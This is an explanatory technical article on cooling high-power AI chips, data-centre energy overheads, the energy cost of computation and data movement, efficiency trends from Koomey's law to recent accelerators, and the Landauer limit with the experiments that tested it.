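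Heat also shortens a chip's life. Over time, current pushes metal atoms along the wires, and the thin insulators break down. The rate of such processes is roughly proportional to exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy an atom needs to move. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 85 °C to 95 °C nearly doubles the rate. Memory tolerates less heat than logic. Van Erp and colleagues give a limit of 85 °C for the stacked memory next to an accelerator's compute dies, and 100 °C for the compute dies themselves.

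### Air, cold plates, immersion and etched channels

Air is the cheapest coolant but the least effective. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic metre of air for the same rise in temperature. A cold plate brings water, usually mixed with propylene glycol and corrosion inhibitors, within a few millimetres of the silicon. Immersion cooling submerges the whole server in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. In the two-phase version, the liquid boils on the hot parts and its vapour condenses on a cold coil above. Another method etches coolant channels into the back of the silicon, which removes the layers between chip and coolant.

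Van Erp and colleagues compared all four on one chip, the Intel i9 9900K, which has about 1.8 cm² of silicon. They took the first three resistances from an earlier study and measured the fourth. They then worked out how much power each method could remove with the chip 70 °C above the coolant. Dividing by the area gives the heat flux:

| Method | Power | Heat flux |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 150 W | 83 W/cm² |
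| Cold plate | 190 W | 105 W/cm² |
| Two-phase immersion | 280 W | 155 W/cm² |
| Etched channels | 420 W | 232 W/cm² |

Immersion did better than the cold plate mostly because the immersion test used a metal interface layer instead of paste. On this processor, the lid and the two layers of paste alone had a resistance of 0.17 °C per watt, while the etched channels had 0.16 for the entire path. Even a perfect cold plate on top of the lid would therefore have had a higher total resistance than the channels. A cold plate would compare better on a chip without a lid, which has one fewer layer of paste.

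Desktop chips also make the weaker methods look somewhat better, because heat from a small piece of silicon can spread sideways into a much larger lid. Heat has less room to spread from large accelerator dies packed close together. The cold plates in Nvidia's racks, however, are evidently better than the one in the table. With 45 °C water, which leaves a margin of 55 °C, the tested plate would remove only about 82 W/cm².

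### Water inside the silicon

*High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI* (Tuckerman and Pease, 1981) was the first paper to show how much heat water could remove from chips. Some engineers at the time thought that physical limits on heat transfer would hold closely spaced chips to about 20 W/cm². At Stanford, Tuckerman and Pease split the thermal resistance into three parts: conduction through the silicon, transfer from the silicon into the water, and the warming of the water as it flows. They could make the first part tiny by putting the water channels close to the circuits, and the third small by pumping enough water.

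The remaining resistance was in the transfer of heat into the water. In a narrow channel the water flows smoothly, without mixing, so heat reaches the middle of the stream only by conduction from the wall. A narrower channel shortens that distance and lowers the resistance. Water's viscosity sets the practical limit, because at a given pressure much less water gets through a narrower channel and it warms up more on the way. For a chip one centimetre square and a pressure of about two atmospheres, they calculated a best width of 57 micrometres, roughly that of a human hair.

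Tuckerman and Pease etched channels about 50 micrometres wide and 300 deep into a silicon wafer, with walls of the same width between them, and sealed them with a glass plate. A thin metal film on the other side served as a heater in place of real circuits. With 8.6 cubic centimetres of water a second, the best device removed 790 W/cm² while its hottest point rose 71 °C above the incoming water, a thermal resistance of 0.09 °C per watt. By their formulas, the warming of the water accounts for about 0.03 °C per watt of this, and heat transfer from the walls to the water accounts for most of the rest. Pushing the water through took less than 2 W, calculated as pressure times flow, though a real pump would draw more.

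*A Practical Implementation of Silicon Microchannel Coolers* (Electronics Cooling, 2007) reports that a separate silicon cooler bonded to a high-power chip removed over 500 W/cm² in the laboratory. This design kept the channels out of the chip itself but added one interface layer.

Cooling has worked less well on working processors than on heaters, because processors produce heat so unevenly. Van Erp's team, from the Swiss company Corintis and Microsoft, used an optimisation program to design channels for an uneven chip. Starting from an estimated map of where the chip produced heat, the program placed fine, closely spaced channels over the hot spots and wide ones elsewhere, in a pattern that resembles blood vessels. The team etched such a design 230 micrometres deep into an Intel i7 and raised its clock speed until a core overheated or the chip reached its highest safe voltage. The chip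 reached 4.7 GHz at 160 W (106 W/cm²) with air cooling and 5.0 GHz at 250 W (168 W/cm²) with a cold plate. With the etched channels it reached 5.3 GHz at 350 W, where the voltage limit stopped the test before any core overheated. The estimated maximum was 234 W/cm². The chip used 2.2 times as much power to run 13% faster than on air, so better cooling alone is an inefficient way to increase speed.

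In September 2025 Microsoft announced its own tests, using channels that Corintis had helped to design. Bolgar reported in *AI chips are getting hotter* that the channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates, depending on the workload, and cut the maximum temperature rise of the silicon inside a GPU by 65%. These figures probably reflect nearly the same measurement, since a 65% smaller temperature rise means about 2.9 times lower thermal resistance. Microsoft also cooled a server running the services behind a simulated Teams meeting. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) states that such channels can remove more than 1,000 W/cm², but that figure comes from other researchers' publications, and Microsoft has not reported a heat flux for its GPU test.

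Bolgar reports that the channels have to be deep enough to carry the coolant without clogging but shallow enough not to weaken the silicon, and that the package must not leak. Microsoft's team went through four designs in a year. Van Erp and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well the channels resist clogging and erosion over years of use, and that chip designers and factories would need common standards. Corintis sells cooling technology and its co-founder has applied for a patent on the method, so the company is likely to be optimistic about the prospects. The basic finding, that removing the layers of paste and metal helps a great deal, agrees with 45 years of experiments.

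### Chip and rack power

The power of the largest chips rose from about 250 W in 2010 to 1,500 W in 2024, according to figures cited by van Erp and colleagues. Part of the increase came from higher heat flux, because voltages were hardly falling, and part came from more silicon per package. The flagship accelerators of 2025 drew about 1,400 W each, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) for Nvidia's GB300 and Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts* (2025) for its main rival.

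Rack power has grown even faster. The accelerators in a rack of four H100 servers draw 22.4 kW, while those in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs draw up to 166 kW. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the Rubin rack at 227 kW to cover the other components too. A design for AMD's competing system allows 246 kW, according to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8* lists racks of up to 305 kW.

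The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in April 2026 that the power density of AI servers had risen 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. It expects another fourfold rise by 2027, which would make the increase 44-fold in seven years. The IEA compares the heat from one advanced rack to that of 30 domestic gas boilers.

Chipmakers pack accelerators this tightly because signals take more time and energy to travel farther. At these densities, air cannot cool the rack even where it could still cool a single chip. Removing 227 kW with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 12.5 cubic metres of air a second. To pass through the front of a rack 60 cm wide and two metres high, that air would have to move at more than 10 metres a second. Water that warms by the same amount can remove the heat at a flow of 3.6 litres a second.

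### Why cooling raises PUE

Cooling is usually the largest part of the overhead that PUE measures, followed by losses in power conversion. Lighting adds very little. Within a cooling system, the chiller, a refrigeration machine, uses the most energy. A data centre needs one when its coolant has to be colder than the outdoor air allows. The thermodynamic minimum work to take one joule of heat from water at 20 °C and release it at 45 °C, hot enough to escape into summer air, is 25 ÷ 293, or 0.085 joules. Real chillers need two or three times as much, so one that ran all year would add about 0.2 to a data centre's PUE, before any fans or pumps.

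Warm coolant avoids most of this. If water can enter the racks at 45 °C, outdoor air can cool it directly for most of the year in most places, so cooling needs power only for pumps and fans. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's case for this approach. Van Erp and colleagues cite an estimate that the water would have to be supplied at 60 °C for data centres anywhere in the United States to run all year without chillers or evaporation. At that temperature, the compute silicon can be only 40 °C hotter than the coolant and the memory only 25 °C hotter, so the coolant has to get closer to the chip. A chip cooled by warmer water also runs hotter and leaks more current, which offsets some of the saving.

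Switching to liquid cooling can raise a data center's PUE even as it cuts total energy use, because PUE counts server fans as computing equipment. In thin servers without GPUs, fans can take up to a quarter of the power. If the electronics use 100 units of energy, the server fans 15, and cooling and power conversion outside the servers 20, the PUE is 135 ÷ 115, or 1.17. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and nothing else changes, the total falls to 120, but the PUE rises to 1.20. Some racks still need both liquid and air. Lenovo's version of Nvidia's GB300 rack cools the processors with liquid and the storage drives and network modules with air. Nvidia's Rubin compute trays have no fans.

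Evaporating water is another way to avoid chillers. A cooling tower lets part of its water evaporate, which removes about 2.4 million joules for each litre. A data centre that sheds 100 MW entirely in this way loses about 3.6 million litres of water a day, before counting the water it has to drain to keep salts from building up. A cooling tower uses much less electricity than a chiller but can strain water supplies in a dry region. A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, uses no water but cannot bring the coolant below the temperature of the outdoor air. Warmer coolant makes dry coolers practical, which eases the trade-off between water and electricity. A fair comparison should also count the water that power stations evaporate to generate a chiller's electricity.

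### Stacked chips and the ceiling on heat flux

Every cooling method has a maximum heat flux. For their microchannel method, Tuckerman and Pease estimated it as the permitted temperature rise multiplied by an effective conductivity of 0.13 W per centimetre per degree, divided by the channel width. With channels 50 micrometres wide and a rise of 50 °C, the maximum is 1,300 W/cm², about ten times Rubin's average. Narrower channels would raise it but require higher pressure. Heat removal therefore does not yet set a physical limit on flat chips. Microsoft's Sashi Majety told Bolgar that anyone still relying heavily on traditional cold plates in five years could be stuck, but that warning was about one cooling technique.

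Operators now face a cost for cooling, though so far it is modest next to the price of the chips. TechRadar's *Got a spare $50,000* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,710 for the liquid cooling hardware in a Rubin rack, up from $49,860 for the previous generation. That is under $800 per GPU. The estimate leaves out the pipes, pumps and coolers in the rest of the building, which cost the most for owners of older data centres built for air cooling.

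Stacking chips shortens the wires between them but makes them harder to cool, because all their heat must leave through the same surface and the lower chip's heat must first cross the upper one. At 100 W/cm², a layer of silicon 100 micrometres thick adds less than 1 °C. A polymer filler in the joint between chips, a tenth as thick but 150 times less conductive, adds about 10 °C, and a stack of memory chips has many joints. This is one reason memory is hard to keep below 85 °C even though it produces less heat than the logic beside it.

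Designers can arrange a stack so that its hottest circuits are nearest the cooler. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that the MI455X, which AMD expected to reach customers in volume in the second half of 2026, has four compute dies on top of each of two base dies that hold cache and connections. AMD bonds the dies directly, without filler. This works for one hot layer over a cooler one, but ten compute layers, each producing as much heat per square centimetre as Rubin at 2,300 W, would send about 1,340 W/cm² through the top, roughly Tuckerman and Pease's estimate for 50-micrometre channels. Microsoft's engineers have proposed letting coolant flow between the layers, around small pillars that hold the chips apart. Each layer would then have its own cooling surface, but the gaps would lengthen the connections that stacking is meant to shorten.

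## Where a chip's energy goes and how quickly efficiency has improved

Designers stack chips despite the heat because moving data takes more energy over longer distances. In a current accelerator, fetching a number from memory takes hundreds of times as much energy as doing one calculation with it.

### The energy of single events

Many writers still use the energy measurements that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014 for 45-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from about 2008. As *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) restates them, a floating-point operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (pJ), depending on the operation and number format. Reading from a cache, a small memory on the chip, took 10 to 100 pJ, and reading 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 20 to 40 pJ per bit.

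Ho and colleagues compiled a newer list in 2023. The table sets it beside figures for 45-nanometre chips and estimates from 2026, all in femtojoules (fJ). A picojoule (pJ) is 1,000 fJ. The table's arithmetic figure for 45 nanometres is half the energy of a 16-bit multiply-add, which Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put at 1.5 pJ in his 2023 talk *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*. The cache figures come from *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), for a 64-kilobyte memory, and *LLMET* (2026), for 40- and 128-megabyte memories.

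| Event | 45 nm chips | Ho and colleagues, 2023 | 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | | 0.1–100 fJ | |
| One FP16 operation | 750 fJ | 150 fJ | |
| Reading a bit from on-chip cache | 700 fJ | | 500–900 fJ |
| Moving a bit across a chip | | 600 fJ | |
| Sending a bit to another chip | | 1,000–10,000 fJ | |
| Reading a bit from external memory | 20,000–40,000 fJ | 5,000 fJ | 3,000–6,700 fJ |

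Ho and colleagues put the energy of storing a bit in external memory at about 10 fJ, one five-hundredth of the energy needed to read it. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015), memory cells take only slightly more energy to switch than logic does, and most of the energy goes into moving data between the cells and the outside.

The 2026 estimates for external memory all concern high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory next to an accelerator's compute dies, and they differ by more than a factor of two. *FlashAccel* (2026) uses 2.99 pJ per bit for the current generation, HBM3E, and *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44. *LLMET* uses between 5.7 and 6.6, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) projects 6.2 to 6.7 for the next generation, HBM4. Manufacturers disclose their figures only under confidentiality agreements,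 so researchers have to estimate.

The higher estimates have better support, at least for memory under heavy load. Olgun's team measured up to 248 W of memory power on Nvidia H200 accelerators, about 35% of each chip's 700 W. The H200's memory can deliver 4.8 terabytes a second, so 248 W is about 6.5 pJ per bit if the test reached full speed. The energy also depends on the data. In HBM2, an older generation of memory, data that flipped every wire of one internal connection took 29% more power than data that left them unchanged.

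Horowitz's numbers for external memory are therefore several times too high for current accelerators, although *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives them as the energy use in "modern process technologies". They are more accurate for the ordinary memory modules in servers.

### Fetching one number

At 5 pJ per bit, fetching a 16-bit number from external memory takes 80 pJ, about 530 times the 0.15 pJ needed for an FP16 operation on it. With the 2026 estimates, the ratio is between roughly 320 and 710. The number also has to travel across the processor. Dally estimates that a 48-millimetre round trip on a large GPU die takes 4.8 pJ per bit, which would add 77 pJ.

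If the H100 fetched a new number from memory for each of its 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the fetches alone would draw 80 kW, over 100 times the chip's 700 W. Its memory can supply at most 3.35 terabytes a second, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> numbers, so to run at full speed the chip has to do some 600 operations for each number it fetches. Even then, the memory would take about 130 W of the 700 W.

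### Why wires improve slowly

Shrinking a transistor lowers its capacitance, but a wire's capacitance depends on its length and on the ratio of its width to its distance from its neighbours. Shrinking every dimension of the cross-section by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged, so the capacitance per unit length stays the same. Ho and colleagues checked industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 and found about 2 picofarads per centimetre throughout.

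At 1 V, a millimetre of wire with 0.2 picofarads of capacitance turns ½*CV*², or 100 fJ, into heat each time its voltage changes. Dally uses the same figure for moving a bit one millimetre. He puts an addition at about 1 fJ per bit, so moving a bit a hundredth of a millimetre takes about as much energy as adding it.

Wires between neighbouring gates get shorter as the gates move closer together, but wires that cross a chip do not, because chips have not shrunk. An H100 is still about 28 millimetres on a side. Making a wire thinner raises its resistance by more than it lowers its capacitance, so signals slow down. Better insulation between wires could at best cut capacitance to about a quarter of its value with silicon dioxide, and the materials that come closest to that limit tend to be too brittle for chip factories. Lowering the voltage is therefore the main remaining way to save energy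 on long wires, but voltage has hardly fallen since the mid-2000s. According to a 2004 study cited by Ho and colleagues, wires already accounted for about half of dynamic power.

Cache memory has the same problem because reading it mostly means driving long wires. In a Google comparison of 45- and 7-nanometre chips, summarised by the chip-design software maker Cadence, the energy of an operation fell 2.6-fold on average, but that of a cache access fell only 1.3- to 2.4-fold. *LLMET* estimates that a 1-gigabyte cache would use 2.78 pJ per bit at 7 nanometres and 2.42 pJ at 3 nanometres, a 13% saving from several years of progress in manufacturing.

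### Caches, batches and stacked memory

A cache sits close to the arithmetic circuits and holds numbers that the chip will soon need again. In Dally's figures, fetching a word takes 640 pJ from external memory, 50 pJ from a large on-chip memory and 5 pJ from a small one next to the arithmetic. Cache cannot simply replace external memory, because a larger cache has longer wires and so uses more energy per bit. At 3 nanometres, *LLMET* puts a 128-megabyte cache at 0.92 pJ per bit and a one-gigabyte cache at 2.42 pJ per bit, and the latter is not far below the lowest estimates for HBM.

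In Google's tests of its TPU v4 accelerator, turning on an extra block of on-chip memory raised the total from 32 to 160 megabytes and made the chip 1.18 times as fast and 1.24 times as efficient (*TPU v4*, 2023).

Batching means processing several requests together so that they share each fetch of a model parameter. To produce one word, or part of a word, a language model typically multiplies each of its parameters by another number and adds the product to a running sum. For a single request, an 80 pJ fetch supports only these two operations, so fetching uses 40 pJ per operation. With 64 requests in a batch, this falls to 0.6 pJ, slightly less than the 0.7 pJ that the whole H100 uses per operation at full speed. Requests can't share the stored contents of each user's conversation, which the chip has to fetch separately. Large batches also make users wait.

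Stacked memory shortens the distance data travels to the processor. An ordinary memory chip has 4 to 16 data connections and sits some distance away on a circuit board, so each connection needs strong, fast signals. An HBM stack has thousands of connections to a processor a few millimetres away, and each can run more slowly and with less energy. According to Google's comparison, packaging of this kind reduced the energy of external memory access by a factor of 6.3.

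Most of the remaining energy goes to moving data inside the stack. The model in *RPU* assigns 0.18 pJ per bit to opening a row of memory cells and 0.25 pJ to the interface with the processor. The rest goes to moving data sideways, at 0.2 pJ per millimetre, and through vertical connections, at about 0.15 pJ per layer. In the same model, a much smaller stack could use 1.45 pJ per bit, but it would hold only 768 megabytes. Olgun and colleagues project a much smaller gain for new full-size HBM, with HBM4 using only 4% to 10% less energy per bit than HBM3E at the same data rate.

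Cerebras, an American company, makes one processor from an entire silicon wafer, so data can travel far without leaving the silicon. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that moving a byte between H100s took 34,454 times as much energy as moving one 161 millimetres across the wafer. The energy used by the wires cannot explain most of that ratio. At Dally's figure of 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, the wafer transfer would use 16 pJ per bit, so the H100 transfer would have to use more than 500,000 pJ per bit. Ho and colleagues give 1 to 10 pJ for sending a bit off a chip, so the H100 measurement probably includes the power that the rest of the GPU draws during the transfer.

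### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford, and his colleagues calculated the efficiency of computers in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011). They divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of the performance figures came from a history by the economist William Nordhaus, which they combined with power measurements for machines ranging from personal computers to mainframes. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend engineers call Koomey's law. Efficiency doubled even faster in the era of vacuum tubes, every 1.35 years, so the trend began before transistors started shrinking.

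The paper expected the trend to continue, but its own data already showed a slowdown. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), Koomey describes returning to those data and finding that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. The chipmaker AMD then gave him figures for its products from 2008 to 2016, which matched the slower trend almost exactly. His post *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”, is in IEEE Spectrum this month* (2015) gives 2.7 years, the figure usually cited. At that rate, efficiency improves about 13-fold in a decade, compared with about 100-fold when it doubles every 1.5 years.

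Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger noted in Electronic Design that most computers run at full speed only 1% to 2% of the time, so their power use when nearly idle matters more. On a standard server test, efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016, while efficiency at 10% load doubled every 1.7 years. The gains at low load came from switching off idle parts, and they shrink as idle power approaches zero. They also matter less for accelerators, which operators try to keep busy.

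More recent studies use different machines and methods. *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* (Koomey) counted each machine on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers once, in the year it started work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that efficiency at FP16 rose 1.34-fold a year among the ten leading machines, mainly because their owners bought new chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided the TDP of data-centre GPUs by their maximum speed and found that energy per operation fell 31% a year at FP16 and 42% a year at the shortest number format each chip supported. The table converts these rates into doubling times.

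| Machines | Period | Efficiency measured | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | full load, measured power | 1.57 years |
| The same data after 2000 | 2000–2009 | full load, measured power | 2.6 years |
| Servers | 2009–2016 | full load, standard test | 2.9 years |
| Fastest supercomputers | 2009–2019 | maximum output | 2.1 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | FP16, whole system | 2.4 years |
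| Data-centre GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16, at TDP | 1.9 years |
| Data-centre GPUs | 2016–2024 | shortest format, at TDP | 1.3 years |

The last row compares 4-bit operations on new chips with operations on longer numbers on old chips, so it isn't good evidence that accelerators have restored the old pace. Listing the chips one by one reveals a problem with the FP16 row too.

### Successive accelerators at the same precision

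These figures for Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs divide the maximum FP16 speed in the company's specifications by TDP:

| Chip | Year | FP16 operations per second | TDP | FLOP per joule | Gain over the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 300 W | 0.07 × 10<sup>12</sup> | |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 300 W | 0.42 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 5.9× |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 400 W | 0.78 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.9× |
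| H100 | 2022 | 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 700 W | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.8× |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.6× |

Efficiency rose 32-fold in eight years, including a nearly sixfold rise in the one year when the V100 introduced circuits designed for multiplying matrices. From the V100 to the B200, it rose 5.4-fold in seven years, doubling every 2.9 years on average. That is slightly slower than Koomey's rate for ordinary computers after 2000.

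Nvidia advertises mainly FP4 speeds for Rubin, the 2026 successor. It rates the chip at 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> FP4 operations a second in training, which is 15 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule at 2,300 W or 19 × 10<sup>12</sup> at 1,800 W. The B200 does 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> FP4 operations per joule, so this is a 1.7- to 2.2-fold gain in two years. The gain is probably smaller at FP16.

Google Cloud compares its own chips by carbon emitted per operation. It reports that Ironwood, the latest TPU in the comparison, emits 3.7 times less than the TPU v5p, which emits 1.2 times less than the TPU v4. These figures include manufacturing emissions and count the operations the chips performed in service, so they can't be converted into FLOP per joule.

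### Where the accelerator gains came from

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) attributes the rapid efficiency gains up to 2020 to better manufacturing combined with specialised designs. According to the chips' specifications, a P100 working in FP32, the usual format for neural networks in 2016, did 0.035 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, and a B200 working in FP4 does about 255 times as many.

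| Source of the gain | Size, 2016–2024 | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from FP32 to FP4 | 8× | At most two more halvings, to 1 bit |
| Circuits for matrix arithmetic | about 6× | No, little overhead remains |
| Smaller transistors, lower voltage and other design changes | about 5× | Yes, but more slowly |

Shorter numbers gave the largest gain, though far less than the 64-fold that the energy of multiplication alone would suggest, because the energy of moving and storing numbers falls only in proportion to their length. Dally described a 5-nanometre test chip that ran a language model 2.3 times as efficiently with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Plain 4-bit numbers lowered the model's accuracy by 80 percentage points, but giving each group of 64 numbers its own scale factor cut the loss to 0.7 points. Methods like this made 4-bit floating-point numbers usable,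 and designers may find similar ones for 2-bit numbers, but no format can use less than one bit per number.

Specialised circuits save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. By Dally's figures, a single FP16 multiply-add on a GPU takes 1.5 pJ, plus 30 pJ of overhead to fetch and decode the instruction and collect the numbers. A matrix instruction uses 110 pJ for arithmetic with about the same overhead, which is only 22% of the arithmetic energy. Eliminating that overhead would make the chip at most 1.2 times as efficient.

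Google's TPUs take the same idea further with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each number passes from one multiplier to the next. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025), one of the TPU's designers, said that this reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold. On the TPU v4 each input serves 128 multipliers, compared with 4 on Nvidia's A100. This is likely one reason the A100 drew 30% to 90% more power in Google's comparison, although Google's engineers said they could not fully explain the gap. Once a chip reuses numbers this much, a larger grid saves little more.

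Each new generation of smaller transistors still improves efficiency, but by less than the generation names suggest. The 2.6-fold improvement between the 45 and 7 nanometre generations took about ten years, which is a doubling every seven. Accelerators improved faster, partly because their makers used more silicon at a lower voltage. Dally put the voltage at about 0.5 V in 2023, which halves the switching energy compared with 0.7 V. Makers can lower the voltage further by spreading the same work over more silicon, until the circuits become too slow or leak too much.

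Memory design affects how close a chip comes to its maximum speed in real use and how much of its power goes on fetching data. It does not appear in the split because maximum speed is calculated as if the data were already on the chip. Accelerators have already made a large saving by moving to stacked memory beside the processor, and HBM4 adds little to it. Another large saving would require shortening the path between memory and processor again, for instance by placing memory directly on top of the processor. The processor's heat would then have to pass through the memory, which is more sensitive to heat.

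## How much further efficiency can go

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed a minimum energy for erasing a bit, now called the Landauer limit. Real chips use thousands of times more energy than this to change a bit. How much ordinary silicon can still narrow the gap depends on reliability, wiring and voltage.

### The Landauer limit

Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy is *k* ln 2. To erase the bit, the computer sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is then possible, and the entropy is *k* ln 1, or zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Heat *Q* that flows into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*.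 Therefore

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 K, *kT* ln 2 is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, or 2.9 zeptojoules (zJ). Ho and colleagues give 4 zJ, which is closer to *kT* alone.

Frank (2018), in *Back to the Future*, explained the same result through the laws of motion. These laws are reversible, so anyone who knew the exact present state of a closed system could work out its past. Two different states can therefore never turn into the same state. If a cell ends up at 0 whichever value it held, the difference between the two cases must survive elsewhere, in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

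Cooling the chip doesn't avoid the limit. According to Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, the minimum heat per bit falls by less than a factor of five at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. As Frank (2005) pointed out in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, the entropy still has to reach the outside air, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to move it there.

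### Tests with a single particle

Nobody tested the principle directly for about fifty years, because the heat from one bit is far too small to measure with a thermometer. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, calculated the heat from the movements of a single particle. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in water. The laser jumped between two points 10,000 times a second, so the bead behaved as if it sat in one of two wells with a barrier between them. The left well represented 0 and the right well 1.

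To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser over one second, which lowered the barrier from more than 8*kT* to 2.2*kT*. They then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead to the right with a steadily growing force. After up to 40 seconds they stopped the drag and raised the barrier again. The bead nearly always ended on the right, wherever it had started. They recorded its position with a camera about 500 times a second and calculated the heat by multiplying the force by the distance the bead moved.

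They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. Fast cycles released the most heat, and slow ones approached the limit of *kT* ln 2. Single cycles sometimes fell below the limit because water molecules happened to push the bead the right way, but the average did not. In a fuller account, *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto fitted the heat as a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration. The constant was 0.72*kT*, against a predicted 0.69*kT*. The predicted formula gives 1.5*kT* for a ten-second cycle, more than twice the limit.

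In the experiment, the bead ended in the wrong well at least 5% of the time, and the published heat is an average over only the successful cycles. The team also assumed that lowering and raising the barrier added no heat on average, though their simulations estimated the omitted heat at about a tenth of the limit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided most of these problems by simulating the wells. A camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and electrodes pushed it with the force that a well of the chosen shape would have exerted. This allowed a barrier of 13*kT*, high enough to prevent accidental jumps. Extrapolated to very slow cycles, the work of erasure was (0.71 ± 0.03)*kT*. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the wells, so the particle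 could end up on either side and no information was lost. The work was 0.05*kT*, close to the predicted zero.

The control is the more informative result because it links the heat to merging two states rather than to handling the particle. Some physicists and philosophers had long doubted the principle, and these tests resolve much of that doubt. But the exact value of *kT* ln 2 assumes that the two states are equivalent. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with two unequal wells in which erasure took less than this value.

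### Computing without erasing

The limit applies only to logically irreversible operations, which lose information. A NOT gate is logically reversible because its input is always the opposite of its output. An AND gate is irreversible because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs cannot always be recovered from the output.

Landauer saw that a computer could store the leftover information instead of erasing it, but he thought this only postponed the erasure until the memory filled up. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed how to avoid the erasure. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank state without erasing anything. Frank noted that even an AND gate can avoid the limit if it leaves its inputs in place and writes its output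 into a cell known to hold 0. Heat is unavoidable only when a computer overwrites a cell whose contents could have been either value.

Avoiding erasure takes extra memory or time. According to Demaine and colleagues, the general methods for making any program reversible square the memory it needs or lengthen its running time exponentially, with compromises in between. Some tasks need much less extra. Exploring a network link by link takes about the same time and memory whether or not the program is reversible. But a reversible version of a standard method for finding shortest paths would need roughly 10,000 times as much memory on a network with 10,000 links.

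Reversible logic alone also does not eliminate energy loss. Conventional chips lose 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), and a wire carrying a bit is already logically reversible. The circuit must also recover the energy stored in each signal, which requires moving charge slowly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites an experiment in which moving charge through a resistor released much less than *kT* ln 2 of heat, because the transfer erased nothing. Building whole processors this way is much harder than moving charge through one resistor.

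### Why silicon stops above the floor

The Semiconductor Research Corporation and Semiconductor Industry Association put the energy of changing one bit in 2020 processors at about 10 attojoules (aJ), or 10<sup>-17</sup> joules. That is about 3,500 times the Landauer limit, a gap of nearly 12 doublings, but conventional chips cannot close most of that gap.

The first obstacle is thermal noise. The chance that random thermal motion flips a signal of energy *E* is roughly exp(−*E*/*kT*), so a signal of only *kT* ln 2 would be wrong half the time. Frank considered about 40*kT*, or one electronvolt, the practical minimum, because it cuts the error rate to around one in 10<sup>17</sup>. An H100 with a tenth of its transistors switching at each clock tick makes 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> switches a second, so at that energy it would still make about 150 errors a second. Cutting that to one error a year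 would take about 61*kT*, or 0.25 aJ, which is almost 90 times the Landauer limit. Frank argued that error-correcting codes do not help, since a coded bit needs at least as much energy in total for the same reliability.

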